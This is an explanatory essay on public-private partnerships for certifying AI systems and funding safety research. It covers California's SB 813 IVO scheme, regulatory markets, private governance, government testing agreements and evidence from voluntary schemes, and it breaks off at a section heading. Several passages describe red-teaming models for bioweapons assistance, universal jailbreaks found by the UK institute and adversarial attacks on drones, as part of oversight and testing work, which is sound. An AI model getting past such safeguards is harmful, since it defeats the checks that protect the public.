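# Public-private partnerships for certifying AI systems and funding safety techniques

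## What these partnerships are and why governments enter them

In a public-private partnership for AI safety, a government and private bodies share the work of certifying AI systems, funding safety techniques, or both. A system is certified when an organization outside the company that built it formally states that it meets a written standard. A safety technique is any method that makes an AI system less likely to cause harm or makes its dangers easier to detect. The private partners may be auditing firms, non-profit laboratories, universities, insurers or AI developers. The practical question is when these partnerships make AI systems safer rather than only producing certificates.

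Several governments have begun to build these partnerships. In September 2026 California's governor signed Senate Bill 813, under which a state agency will designate private "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) to assess the risks of AI systems (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government promised £11 million for new ways of testing AI and a consortium to turn AI auditing into a profession.

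The phrase "public-private partnership" more often refers to projects such as roads and hospitals. The World Bank's *PPP Reference Guide* (2021) defines one as a long-term contract in which a private party provides a public asset or service, bears significant risk and earns more or less according to its performance, but acknowledges that no single definition is internationally accepted. AI certification fits this definition poorly. The developer often hires the certifier, so the state buys nothing. Tying pay to results also suits a road operator but not a certifier, and California bars IVOs from accepting any payment that depends on what their assessment finds. Research funding is closer to the definition because the government does pay for the work, but it can't specify a discovery in advance as it could a bridge.

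### One claim, followed from test to certificate

Suppose a developer announces that its newest model will not help anyone build a biological weapon. Governments already ask about this. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to give the federal government their test results on whether those models made bioweapons easier to build. The Trump administration rescinded the order in January 2025 (Hadfield and Clark, 2026, *Regulatory Markets*).

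Nobody can check the claim as it stands, because "help" could mean anything from a textbook definition to a working protocol. Someone has to write a **standard**, a requirement against which others can judge the system or the company. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds. A performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and leaves the material to the manufacturer, whereas a design standard prescribes copper of a given gauge. For the AI model, a performance standard might limit how much better a biology student plans a dangerous experiment with the model than with a search engine. A design standard might require a particular filter on the model's answers. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible, because they leave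 room for better inventions.

An **evaluation** is a test of what the system can do or how it behaves. Here, biologists and security specialists might spend some weeks trying to get the model to give forbidden instructions, a practice known as red-teaming. They produce a score and a list of the attacks that succeeded, but they do not decide whether the model passes.

An **audit** is an outside examination of whether the developer's claims, controls and systems meet the standard. The auditor reads the red team's results and then checks what testing the model cannot show, including whether the testers had the same version that the public will use, whether staff or favoured customers can reach a version without the safeguards, and whether a thief could copy the model and remove them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) strongly emphasise this wider view in *Frontier AI Auditing*, because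 a model can do harm without ever reaching the public, and a sound test of one component can still give a false picture of the company.

**Certification** is a third party's formal statement that the standard is met. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC maintain, counts a body as a third party only if it is independent of the developer and has no interest as a user. A consultant whom the developer hires and controls doesn't qualify, because that is still self-assessment. A hospital that tests the model before buying it doesn't qualify either, because it has an interest as a user.

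**Accreditation** is official recognition that a certifier is competent and independent. In Britain, a national body called UKAS grants it. In California, the Government Operations Agency will have a similar role, designating IVOs. It must also set procedures for suspending or removing them, and the grounds it has to consider include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and cybersecurity lapses. The agency has until January 2028 to write these rules.

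If the model passes, a buyer learns from the certificate that a particular certifier found, on a certain date, that a particular version met a particular standard. That is worth knowing, but a certified model could still help someone build a biological weapon, for several reasons.

A certification standard may miss the danger. Carnahan and Phelps write that a standard covering the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element cannot give confidence in the pot. A bioweapons standard would have the same fault if it covered a model's typed answers but not what the model does when it operates laboratory software. The certificate may also cover the company's procedures rather than the model. *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), by the Certification Working Group, an international panel of academics, auditors and firms, reports that people often mistake a management-system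 certificate for a product certificate. Developers also keep adjusting models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

A certificate also does not settle who pays if an AI system causes harm. Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces a note to the ISO/IEC definition, which says that a statement of conformity does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee. California's legislation requires the agency to publish a notice that its criteria imply no state endorsement of any AI system. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact of an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

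Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold the details of their chemical and biological threat models because those details could help an attacker. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the test in the bioweapons example and have to trust the certifier. Much of the difficulty in designing these partnerships is giving outsiders good reason for that trust.

### Two deficits

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic offer one reason against a government doing all this with its own staff and another against leaving it all to industry.

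Hadfield and Clark call the first problem a technical deficit. Legislators can require an AI system to be "fair" or "robust", but developers still lack the technical detail to know what to build. Older industries have such detail. Canada's toy rules, for example, specify the angle at which to hold a doll's fabric to a flame and how far the flame may travel in seven seconds. Hadfield and Clark argue that the EU's AI Act and NIST's voluntary AI framework contain nothing comparable, because they call for developers to identify and manage risks without specifying how to measure a risk or how much of it is acceptable. A parliament could quickly ban "serious assistance" with bioweapons. It would take much longer to decide which questions to ask the model, how much effort to put into eliciting dangerous answers and what score counts as a pass, and few officials could do it.

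Governments on both sides of the Atlantic have hoped that private standards bodies would fill the gap. Hadfield and Clark call this "a false hope". ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within a company, requires a business to adopt an AI policy, choose its own objectives and assess its impacts against them, but it does not settle the hard technical choices.

Hadfield and Clark's own account of China complicates the argument. China's national standards body requires a generative AI model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. So a state can set numerical thresholds quickly. But Hadfield and Clark add that nobody yet knows how these thresholds affect the quality and cost of the systems. If a government applied them to weapons questions, a model that answered one in twenty would pass.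 The main shortage seems to be of thresholds that anyone has good reason to trust.

The second problem is a democratic deficit. When industry writes the rules, private people who answer to no electorate settle political trade-offs. Most members of ISO's technical committees work for the companies that will apply the standards. The public cannot ordinarily read the results without buying them, and Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards, on condition that they share them with nobody. (In 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that European standards which EU law relies on must be free to read.)

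This mattered little for screw-thread standards, or for the steam-boiler standards that Philadelphia's Franklin Institute drew up in 1836, since everyone wanted to prevent boiler explosions. It matters more for bias in hiring software, because people disagree about what counts as discrimination, and societies have long left that question to courts and legislatures.

Even a standard that seems purely technical can involve a political decision. Hardly anyone wants an AI model that helps to make bioweapons, but a model that refuses every question about viruses is useless to a vaccine researcher. Somebody has to decide how much legitimate science to give up for how much protection, and a committee of engineers has no special claim to make that choice.

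Hadfield and Clark propose a regulatory market, in which government sets the required outcomes and developers must buy oversight from competing, licensed private regulators. This is one of several ways to share the work, and their diagnosis doesn't depend on it. One of them works for a company that would have to buy this oversight.

### What each side brings, and what it wants

The Certification Working Group argues that only governments have the democratic backing to decide what certification is for. Governments can also create demand for certification by requiring it for risky uses or favouring certified systems in their own purchasing. They have expertise on weapons that private firms may lack; the 2023 US order directed the Department of Energy to build tests for nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

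Some governments have enough technical expertise to test frontier models, the most capable ones, quite well. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then dealt with them. This is good evidence for outside testing, but weaker evidence for private certifiers, because the testers worked for the state.

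Capacity is the main thing governments lack. The Certification Working Group found too few officials who understand both AI and certification, and too little money to hire or train more. The shortage is worse in poorer countries. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Dias reports that only 33 countries host data centres capable of training or running AI, and that devising and carrying out tests can take several months or more. Politics matters too. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote California's law, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the state was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to.

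Private certifiers can provide specialists and the capital to develop tests and train staff. Only developers can provide access to the model's inner workings, its training records and the people who built it, but they do not always do so readily. The UK government lists commercial secrecy, pressure to deliver and unawareness of the risks among the reasons firms withhold information from their auditors.

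The partners also want different things. A developer wants to release its model on time, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early. The developer may welcome a certificate as a selling point or as evidence in court that it took care. A certifier wants its fee and a contract for the following year.

Governments also have mixed motives. In the British roadmap, ministers present AI assurance (testing AI systems and vouching for them) as a growth industry, worth about £1 billion in 2024 and potentially more than £18.8 billion by 2035. They also admit that the quality of what assurance firms sell is "currently unclear". A ministry that hopes these firms will succeed as exporters has some reason to be lenient with them.

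### Why certification and funding belong together

Certification and research funding look like separate policies, and governments often run them from separate offices. Each depends on the other, though.

Governments cannot usefully write standards that require safeguards nobody has invented. Hadfield and Clark say that constraining the behaviour of AI systems requires methods that "largely do not yet exist", and that the tools of regulation also need extensive research. Auditing methods are incomplete too. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, with the highest reserved for audits thorough enough to rule out material deception by the company. They judge the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now, which limits what certifiers can check, and call on governments, philanthropists and developers to fund the research needed to reach them.

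Private funders may not invest in AI assurance and safety research without prompting. The British roadmap justifies the £11 million fund on the grounds that market incentives to invest in assurance research are weak. Safety research also has some features of a public good, because a company that pays for it cannot keep all the benefit.

Publicly funded safety techniques also depend on certification for their adoption. If a publicly funded laboratory finds a reliable but expensive way to remove dangerous virology knowledge from a model without damaging the rest of its biology knowledge, a developer that adopts the method bears a cost that its rivals avoid, and customers cannot see the difference. Brundage and colleagues warn that careless companies can make the same safety claims for less money. A standard that required the method, or results that only the method could achieve, would give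 developers a reason to use it, and a certificate would show buyers that they had. The Certification Working Group similarly argues that certifiers will not invest in tests and training unless they expect enough demand to earn a return.

There are signs that demand for AI assurance is growing. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that investors are asking for assurance evidence and insurers are weighing it in decisions about cover. techUK is a trade association for technology companies, so it has an interest in the market it describes. It also leads the industry side of Britain's new consortium, which brings certification and research together. A professional body for computing works on qualifications there, while the AI Security Institute and the National Physical Laboratory work on measurement and new methods.

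### Capture and weak accountability

Capture occurs when a regulator, certifier or standards body comes to favour the interests of the industry it oversees. It need not involve bribery. In the bioweapons case, a certifier that hopes to keep a client might choose a less demanding red team, or a committee of developers' engineers might set a passing mark that their models already meet. The resulting certificates could all accurately report that models had passed without making the public any safer.

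Sharing the work makes it easier for everyone involved to avoid accountability when something goes wrong. After a disaster, the developer could point to its certificate, the certifier to the standard, and the state to its notice that it endorsed nothing. The California statute, in the text on GovBuddy, leaves some room for this. Designated IVOs must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on changes in their governance and funding that bear on their independence, but the report need not include what their audits found. The law also does not require developers to hire an IVO.

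A government that wants a partnership to both certify AI systems and fund safety techniques faces its choices in a rough order. It has to divide the work between its own staff and private certifiers, and decide whether certification will be voluntary or compulsory. It then needs a way to accredit certifiers and keep standards current, and rules for how deeply a certifier may inspect a developer. Next, it must decide who chooses the certifier, who pays it and who supervises it afterwards. On the funding side, it must decide which safety techniques deserve public money and how to share the cost with private funders. Finally, it can use liability law, insurance and its own purchasing to reward developers that use those techniques.

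## Dividing the work between the state and private certifiers

Checking an AI model for danger involves four jobs. The first is setting the goal, for instance that the model must not seriously help anyone build a biological weapon. The others are turning that goal into tests with a pass mark, running those tests and inspecting the company, and punishing a developer that fails. A government can keep all four jobs, share them out or leave them to industry.

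| Form | Who sets the goal | Who writes the tests | Who inspects | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Developer | Developer | Developer, or a firm it hires | Nobody outside the company |
| Conventional public regulator | Legislature and agency | Agency | Agency's own inspectors | Agency and courts |
| Regulatory market | Government | Licensed private regulators | Licensed private regulators | Private regulators fine developers; government can revoke a regulator's licence |
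| Private governance | Legislature in outline, private bodies in detail | Licensed private bodies | Licensed private bodies | Private bodies withdraw certificates; government can revoke a body's licence |
| Voluntary government testing | No binding goal | Government institute | Government institute | Nobody |

Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market would make private oversight compulsory for AI developers. The policy analyst Dean Ball's proposal, called private governance, would make it optional and reward the developers that accept it. Both began as academic designs, and American legislators have started to borrow from them.

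### How a regulatory market would work

Clark and Hadfield first circulated their plan for AI in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released the language model GPT-2. Their paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), has the same basic design as the 2026 law-journal version.

The design involves the government, private regulators, and "targets", which are the companies that build or use AI. The private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits, sell regulatory services to the targets. The government requires every target to sign a contract with a private regulator, but lets the target choose which one. It also authorises the private regulators to impose requirements and collect fines. These powers would be unusually wide for a certifier, since an ordinary certifier only reports whether a company meets somebody else's standard.

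The government controls private regulators by licensing them according to outcomes. An outcome can be a number, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. An applicant has to show that its methods will achieve the outcome. After granting a licence, the government measures the results among that regulator's clients. It might compare the accident rates of cars under different regulators, or sample bank transactions to see how much money laundering each regulator missed. If the results are poor, it can attach conditions to the licence, suspend it or revoke it.

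Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. They are not supposed to compete on quality, because the licence is meant to hold it at the level the government has chosen. Regulators have a reason to invest in better methods, because one that finds a cheaper way to reach that level wins clients.

The main purpose of the scheme is to attract private investment in oversight. Clark and Hadfield note that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. They expect oversight to fall behind unless somebody can make money from improving it. They also hope safety researchers will leave AI companies to found regulatory start-ups, and suggest that the safety team at OpenAI, where Clark worked at the time, could become one.

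The scheme could also work across countries more easily than a treaty. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators that check facial recognition systems for unequal treatment of demographic groups. Some audit the training data, some run statistical tests on the system in use, and one convenes human juries. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts, and a company picks one that is licensed in the markets it wants to enter. If Canada and Japan licensed the same regulator, a company could satisfy both countries through it without the two having to agree on a standard.

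### A worked example: attacks on drones

The 2019 paper uses adversarial attacks on commercial drones as an example. In an adversarial attack, someone alters an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an AI model misreads it. In one demonstration, researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with near certainty. Attackers can also alter physical objects, which makes the problem serious for drones that steer using cameras.

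The government first chooses an overseer, perhaps a national aviation agency, or individual cities if local concerns such as pedestrian safety matter most. The overseer sets an outcome, such as a limit on how often attacks succeed against drones in service. The law then requires drone makers, delivery companies or their software suppliers to hire a licensed regulator.

Suppose a firm wants to regulate drones in Los Angeles. It applies to the city with evidence that its methods make models resist attack. If the city grants a licence, San Francisco could accept it without repeating the review. The firm might then require its clients to submit each model for testing before they deploy it. It could keep some types of attack secret so that nobody can train a model merely to pass. It could also help its clients with adversarial training, which means training a model on doctored inputs, and with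 formal verification, which proves mathematically that small changes to an input cannot change the model's answer.

Adversarial training is expensive and can make a drone worse at its ordinary work, so drone companies would prefer a regulator whose methods cost less and harm performance less. The city would audit the regulators and try to break through their defences. It could cap each regulator's market share and require a regulator that loses a client to pass on its test sets and results, so that companies can switch easily. It might reward a regulator that raises standards with temporary exclusive access to part of the market.

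The example works well partly because a tester can attack a drone on purpose and count the failures. The success rate of real attacks would be harder to use, because such attacks may be rare and a successful one may look like an ordinary crash.

Biological weapons are harder still, and Hadfield and Clark use them as the main example in the 2026 version. The government would set a date by which frontier developers must hire a licensed red-teaming company. Since nobody can count the attacks that a safeguard prevented, a group of experts would decide which red-teaming companies get a licence. They would judge whether a company's work justifies high confidence that a model does not help non-state groups produce certain toxins. They would also decide what "high confidence" means, and revise their view as they watched the licensed companies work.

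This is a sensible way to begin, but it gives up much of what made the proposal distinctive. Without a measured outcome, the experts have to judge the red-teamers' technical methods, which Hadfield and Clark think governments are badly placed to do. The experts would also decide how much risk the public should bear. Hadfield and Clark object when committees of engineers in private standards bodies make that kind of choice, although this committee would at least answer to a government.

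### What the model needs

Clark and Hadfield warn that two or three developers could not support a regulatory market, because each regulator needs several clients and has to fear losing them to a rival. Frontier AI does not have many more developers than that. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, told a panel in February 2026 that 12 companies, including all the leading developers, had published frontier safety frameworks, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). Five regulators sharing those 12 companies would have two or three clients each. A regulator that could lose a third of its income if one client left would have a strong reason to keep that client happy.

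If there are only a dozen AI companies, a government also saves little work by watching five regulators instead. Hadfield and Clark suggest the approach for a case in which five or ten regulators replace 1,000 companies as the government's concern. A global market, which they recommend as a source of scale, would not help much, because the dozen already includes the world's leading developers. The model seems better suited to the thousands of firms that use AI in hiring or banking than to the few that build the most capable systems.

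Clients must also be able to switch regulators cheaply, no regulator may dominate, and regulators must not collude or be controlled by their clients. The government needs its own money and technical staff to measure results, and it must be willing to revoke a licence. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model cannot create political will. They also warn that after a serious accident, legislators might start dictating technical details, and companies would then stop taking the private regulators seriously.

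Much of this is still missing. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* describes an April 2024 workshop where 33 experts considered how to put the idea into practice. They concluded that governments needed clearer goals for safe AI and more technical expertise, that somebody had to build the licensing and insurance arrangements, and that pilot projects should come first. Hadfield used to direct the institute, so the audience was sympathetic to the idea.

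### Does competition raise quality or lower it?

Developers may choose the most lenient regulator. The licence is supposed to prevent this by fixing the quality of regulation, so that regulators compete only on cost. This works only if the government notices when a regulator cuts its costs by doing a worse job. Clark and Hadfield look for evidence in older industries.

Credit rating is the most discouraging case. Private agencies rate how likely a borrower is to repay. American regulators began writing these ratings into the rules for banks in the 1930s, and in 1973 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave a few agencies official status without supervising them. Two agencies gave Orange County, California, their top rating a few months before it filed for bankruptcy in 1994. In the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies cut whole classes of mortgage securities from the top grade to junk almost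 overnight. Clark and Hadfield also cite Baghai and Becker's finding that Standard & Poor's recovered from damage to its reputation by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

Competition seems to have lowered the quality of credit ratings, but the government had given up most of its means of preventing this. Courts and regulators shielded the agencies from lawsuits, and a 2006 law barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods used to produce them. The case is therefore good evidence about competition without supervision, but it doesn't show whether supervision would have worked.

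Credit rating agencies show how a threat to revoke a licence can become empty. So many financial rules relied on approved agencies' ratings that the government could hardly withdraw approval from a major agency. An AI certifier that works with most of the leading developers could become equally hard to remove.

Medical device auditing is a more promising example. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, a manufacturer hires one private auditor, and Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States all accept the report. The programme's officials sit in on audits to check the auditors. Participation rose from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. Manufacturers evidently find the programme convenient, but we cannot tell from this whether the devices became safer, and Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to judge. The governments also write the standards, so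 the auditors compete only over inspection.

Legal services in England and Wales come closest to the full model. Since a 2007 Act, a public board has approved and supervised the bodies that regulate lawyers. There were nine of these bodies when Clark and Hadfield wrote. New kinds of legal business won about a third of the market within three to six years, but the regulators hardly competed with each other. They were mostly the old professional bodies in a new form, and they went on regulating much as before. A solicitor who wanted a different regulator would have had to train for a different profession.

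None of these cases shows competition between private regulators making a product safer. The model's central claim is therefore untested, which is a reason to try the model first where failure would do limited harm, as Clark and Hadfield proposed with drones.

### Private governance

Ball names Hadfield and Clark's work as one of the largest influences on private governance, but the two schemes differ on who must take part and who decides what safety requires. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a legislature set up a commission to license several private bodies. Each body would publish its own technical standards for safety and security and audit its member developers once a year. Joining would be optional, but developers that join and earn a certificate would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing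 their models.

The commission would have much less say over goals than the government has in a regulatory market. Ball wants it to judge mainly whether an applicant is technically able to do the certification it proposes. He would not give it broad power to make rules, because he fears political interference. The private bodies would work out what a "heightened standard of care" means in practice. Lawmakers could set numerical targets once they had data on incidents. Until then, private parties would settle more of the political questions than Hadfield and Clark think acceptable.

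Ball also proposes that the private bodies certify whole companies, because models change too often for a certificate on one of them to last. Certification would cover a company's research practices, its security and the models it uses only internally.

Ball relies on collective punishment to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier. Suppose companies A and B both choose certifier C because it is lenient. If B's model then causes a major harm and the commission finds that C supervised B badly, the commission revokes C's licence, and both A and B lose their legal protection. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

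This gives developers a reason to want strict oversight, which most certification schemes don't do. But Ball calls it "a blunt instrument", and it would hurt companies that had done nothing wrong. It also becomes harder to use as a certifier grows. If C certified most of the frontier industry, revoking its licence would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once, and officials might well hesitate, as they did with the credit rating agencies.

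Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, warns that if new certifiers find it hard to enter the market without official help, the government could end up choosing which certifiers exist, and much of the benefit of competition would be lost. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would usually select and pay their own certifiers, a problem that private governance shares with regulatory markets.

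The non-profit Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, has turned Ball's proposal into model legislation. Under this legislation, a state attorney general can revoke a certifier's licence for negligence.

### Governments that test models by agreement

The American and British institutes that test frontier models do so by agreement with the developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

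On 5 May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can find out what a model can do when it does not refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with help from specialists across the government. A private certifier would struggle to match this testing on nuclear or biological weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

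The UK AI Security Institute does similar work. It regularly looks for a "universal jailbreak", a single method of getting past a model's safeguards on many forbidden subjects. Clare told the February panel that the institute's testers could find one within minutes in early 2025, but needed seven to ten hours for the latest models. These results, from a public body that had tested several generations of models, are useful evidence that safeguards have improved, though they don't show whether ten hours is enough.

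If testers find something alarming, they can tell the company, but the agreements do not let either government order a repair, delay the release or impose a fine. NIST says that the agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", and its announcement mentions no pass mark, certificate or penalty. Under an arrangement of this kind, a developer can also decline to submit a model. Hadfield and Clark similarly observe that neither country has required developers to use the government's tests or comply with its standards.

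A newer American scheme is also voluntary. A presidential order asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised a framework for evaluating such models, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders cannot judge whether the tests are any good.

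Voluntary testing also depends on the government's continuing interest. In November the Associated Press reported that the US testing centre, CAISI (now apparently called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), was "tiny", had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). CAISI had announced a new director as recently as May. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

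### The case for a public regulator

A conventional regulator would have the powers that these institutes lack. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares AI with older industries: Boeing does not decide alone whether a new aircraft is ready to fly, and drug companies do not have the final say on whether their trial results are good enough, but AI developers decide what counts as passing. This supports outside inspection of any kind, but public inspectors have some advantages over private ones. They do not depend on developers for business, they can use secret intelligence, and a legislature can give them the right to enter a building, demand records and stop a release.

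The Boeing comparison is awkward because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of its inspection work to Boeing. Before 2004, the FAA appointed engineers inside aviation companies. The companies paid them, but they reported directly to the FAA. Under the later system, companies chose and managed these people themselves. Clark and Hadfield blame this arrangement for the failure to catch the software faults behind two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. They cite a government investigation which found that one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing delegated work and had reviewed the work of nine of them in a year.

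Clark and Hadfield conclude that independent private regulators would do better than a company's own employees, which seems right. But the FAA delegated the work because it had too few staff to keep up with the industry, and then it had too few to check the delegates. A government that licensed private regulators could easily repeat that mistake. Public employment doesn't guarantee independence either. A 2012 investigation upheld complaints that FAA managers had overruled staff who tried to hold Boeing to account.

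Opponents of a public regulator say it would be too slow and would not find the right people. At the February panel, Fathom's Shana Mansbach argued that traditional regulation cannot keep up with AI and that few experts work outside the frontier companies. Ball thinks overseeing AI will require using AI heavily, and that government agencies adopt new technology late. Ball also doubts Congress would pay for the work. The bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has support from both parties, yet it is short of money and relies on outdated computer systems. A single regulator would also attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens, including lawyers, doctors and teachers, who might press it to slow AI down for their own benefit.

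The argument about staff is the weakest of these. Ball concedes in a footnote that the British and American institutes have, "by most accounts", hired able people, and he does not count recruitment among the problems peculiar to government. CAISI's 40 evaluations also suggest that government can hire able people. Speed is a better objection, but it applies more to writing rules than to running tests. The two institutes can change a test whenever they like because the results have no legal effect. A regulator that could block a product would have to consult on its tests and defend them in court, and by then the models might have changed.

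The most serious objections concern funding and political interference, and the recent troubles of the American centre support them. But they also apply to private schemes, because a licensing commission would need a budget and protection from the White House or a state governor. If the commission had fewer technical staff than a full regulator, it would also be easier to mislead.

On this evidence, governments should set the goals and penalties, keep enough testing capacity to check private certifiers' work, and run the most sensitive weapons-related tests themselves. Private certifiers are better suited to routine inspection and to writing tests that have to change every few months.

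Ball argues that companies will share sensitive information only with a body they trust not to use it against them, and therefore prefers a neutral private one. Yet developers already give CAISI, a government body, models with the safeguards removed, perhaps partly because it cannot punish them for what it finds. If CAISI gained that power, it might lose some of their cooperation and would then need a legal right to the access they now give voluntarily.

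## Making certification voluntary or compulsory

A government has to decide whether developers must use private certifiers. A voluntary scheme is easier to get through a legislature, and it lets certifiers practise before much depends on their work. But developers that need inspection can stay out, or join because the certificate is easy to get. Studies of older schemes for chemical plants and websites suggest that careless companies can be keener to join than careful ones.

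### Who joins a voluntary scheme

The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak from a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required its members to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies. Companies that didn't belong to the association did not have to take part. In the early years members did not need outside audits to confirm that they followed the codes, and the association had no real penalties for those that didn't.

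In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared Responsible Care members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. American plants that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals must report their releases to the federal government every year, whether or not their owners belong to the programme. King and Lenox weighted these releases by toxicity and found that members tended to be dirtier than similar firms outside the programme and improved more slowly. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, followed more than 3,000 plants until 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to similar non-member plants.

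The studies suggest that a promise without inspection or penalties changes little, and may even shield companies that do less. They don't show that dirty firms joined to get a badge, because many of these companies already belonged to the association when it adopted the programme.

The TRUSTe seal is a closer match for AI certification, because websites chose to apply for it. TRUSTe charged a site a fee, reviewed its privacy practices and let it display the seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared the list of certified sites with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites, downloaded their programs and signed up for their mailing lists. SiteAdvisor rated about 5.4 per cent of certified sites untrustworthy, against 2.5 per cent of all the sites tested. Most certified sites were fine, but the seal on its own was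 a reason to trust a site slightly less.

Edelman blamed lax checking. Sites with a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, which vetted applicants more carefully, were slightly more trustworthy than average. TRUSTe later paid $200,000 to settle US Federal Trade Commission allegations that it had skipped its promised annual review in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013.

A lenient AI safety certificate can attract the wrong applicants. Suppose it costs $2 million. A developer with a good reputation gains only $1 million from it, because customers already trust it, while a careless rival gains $5 million. Only the careless developer applies. If the certifier then raises its standards, and the careless developer would have to spend another $6 million on safeguards to pass, it drops out too and the scheme has no members. Strictness therefore isn't enough to make a voluntary scheme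 work. The government also has to make the certificate worth more to careful developers, perhaps through legal protection or public contracts, or else make it compulsory.

Frontier AI may suffer less from this than websites did. There are only about a dozen leading developers, and journalists and researchers watch them closely. Many of their customers are businesses that could make use of an audit report if they were allowed to see it, whereas shoppers could do little to check a TRUSTe seal.

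### The American measures of 2026

In 2026, California set up a voluntary scheme and Illinois required annual audits. A bill in Congress that year, the FRONTIER Act, would place greater requirements on the richest developers. The Illinois law and the federal bill both define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
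|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Law | Law | Bill | Bill |
| Scope | Certifiers that want state designation as IVOs | Anyone who audits controls needed to comply with state law on AI | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
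| Duty | None for developers | Auditors must register | Annual audit of compliance with the law | Annual audit of compliance with the developer's own safety framework | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |
| Certifier's qualifications | Agency will write criteria | Staff need suitable skills, but there is no entry test | Expertise in frontier model safety | Expertise in frontier model safety | Federal licence |
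| Payment rule | Market rates, with no payment tied to findings | Reasonable fees allowed | Auditor must avoid specified conflicts of interest | No payment tied to findings | Regulations will cover conflicts of interest and funding |
| Reporting | Annual report on methods and independence | Audit report goes to the client | Developer publishes a redacted report and sends the report to the state | Developer publishes a redacted report and sends it to the federal government | Report to government and developer at least every six months, with a redacted public version |
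| Penalties | IVO can lose its designation | Auditor can lose its registration | Up to $1 million at first, then up to $3 million | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Start | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | One year after enactment | One year after the government licenses an IVO with room for clients |

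Two more states are moving more slowly. Connecticut has chosen a pilot, and Virginia has ordered a study, which the Transparency Coalition describes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia's HB 797 requires a legislative commission on technology to recommend how the state could license IVOs, and legislators could have a bill to consider in early 2027. The coalition, which campaigns for AI laws, advised legislators on several of these measures.

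### California's voluntary scheme

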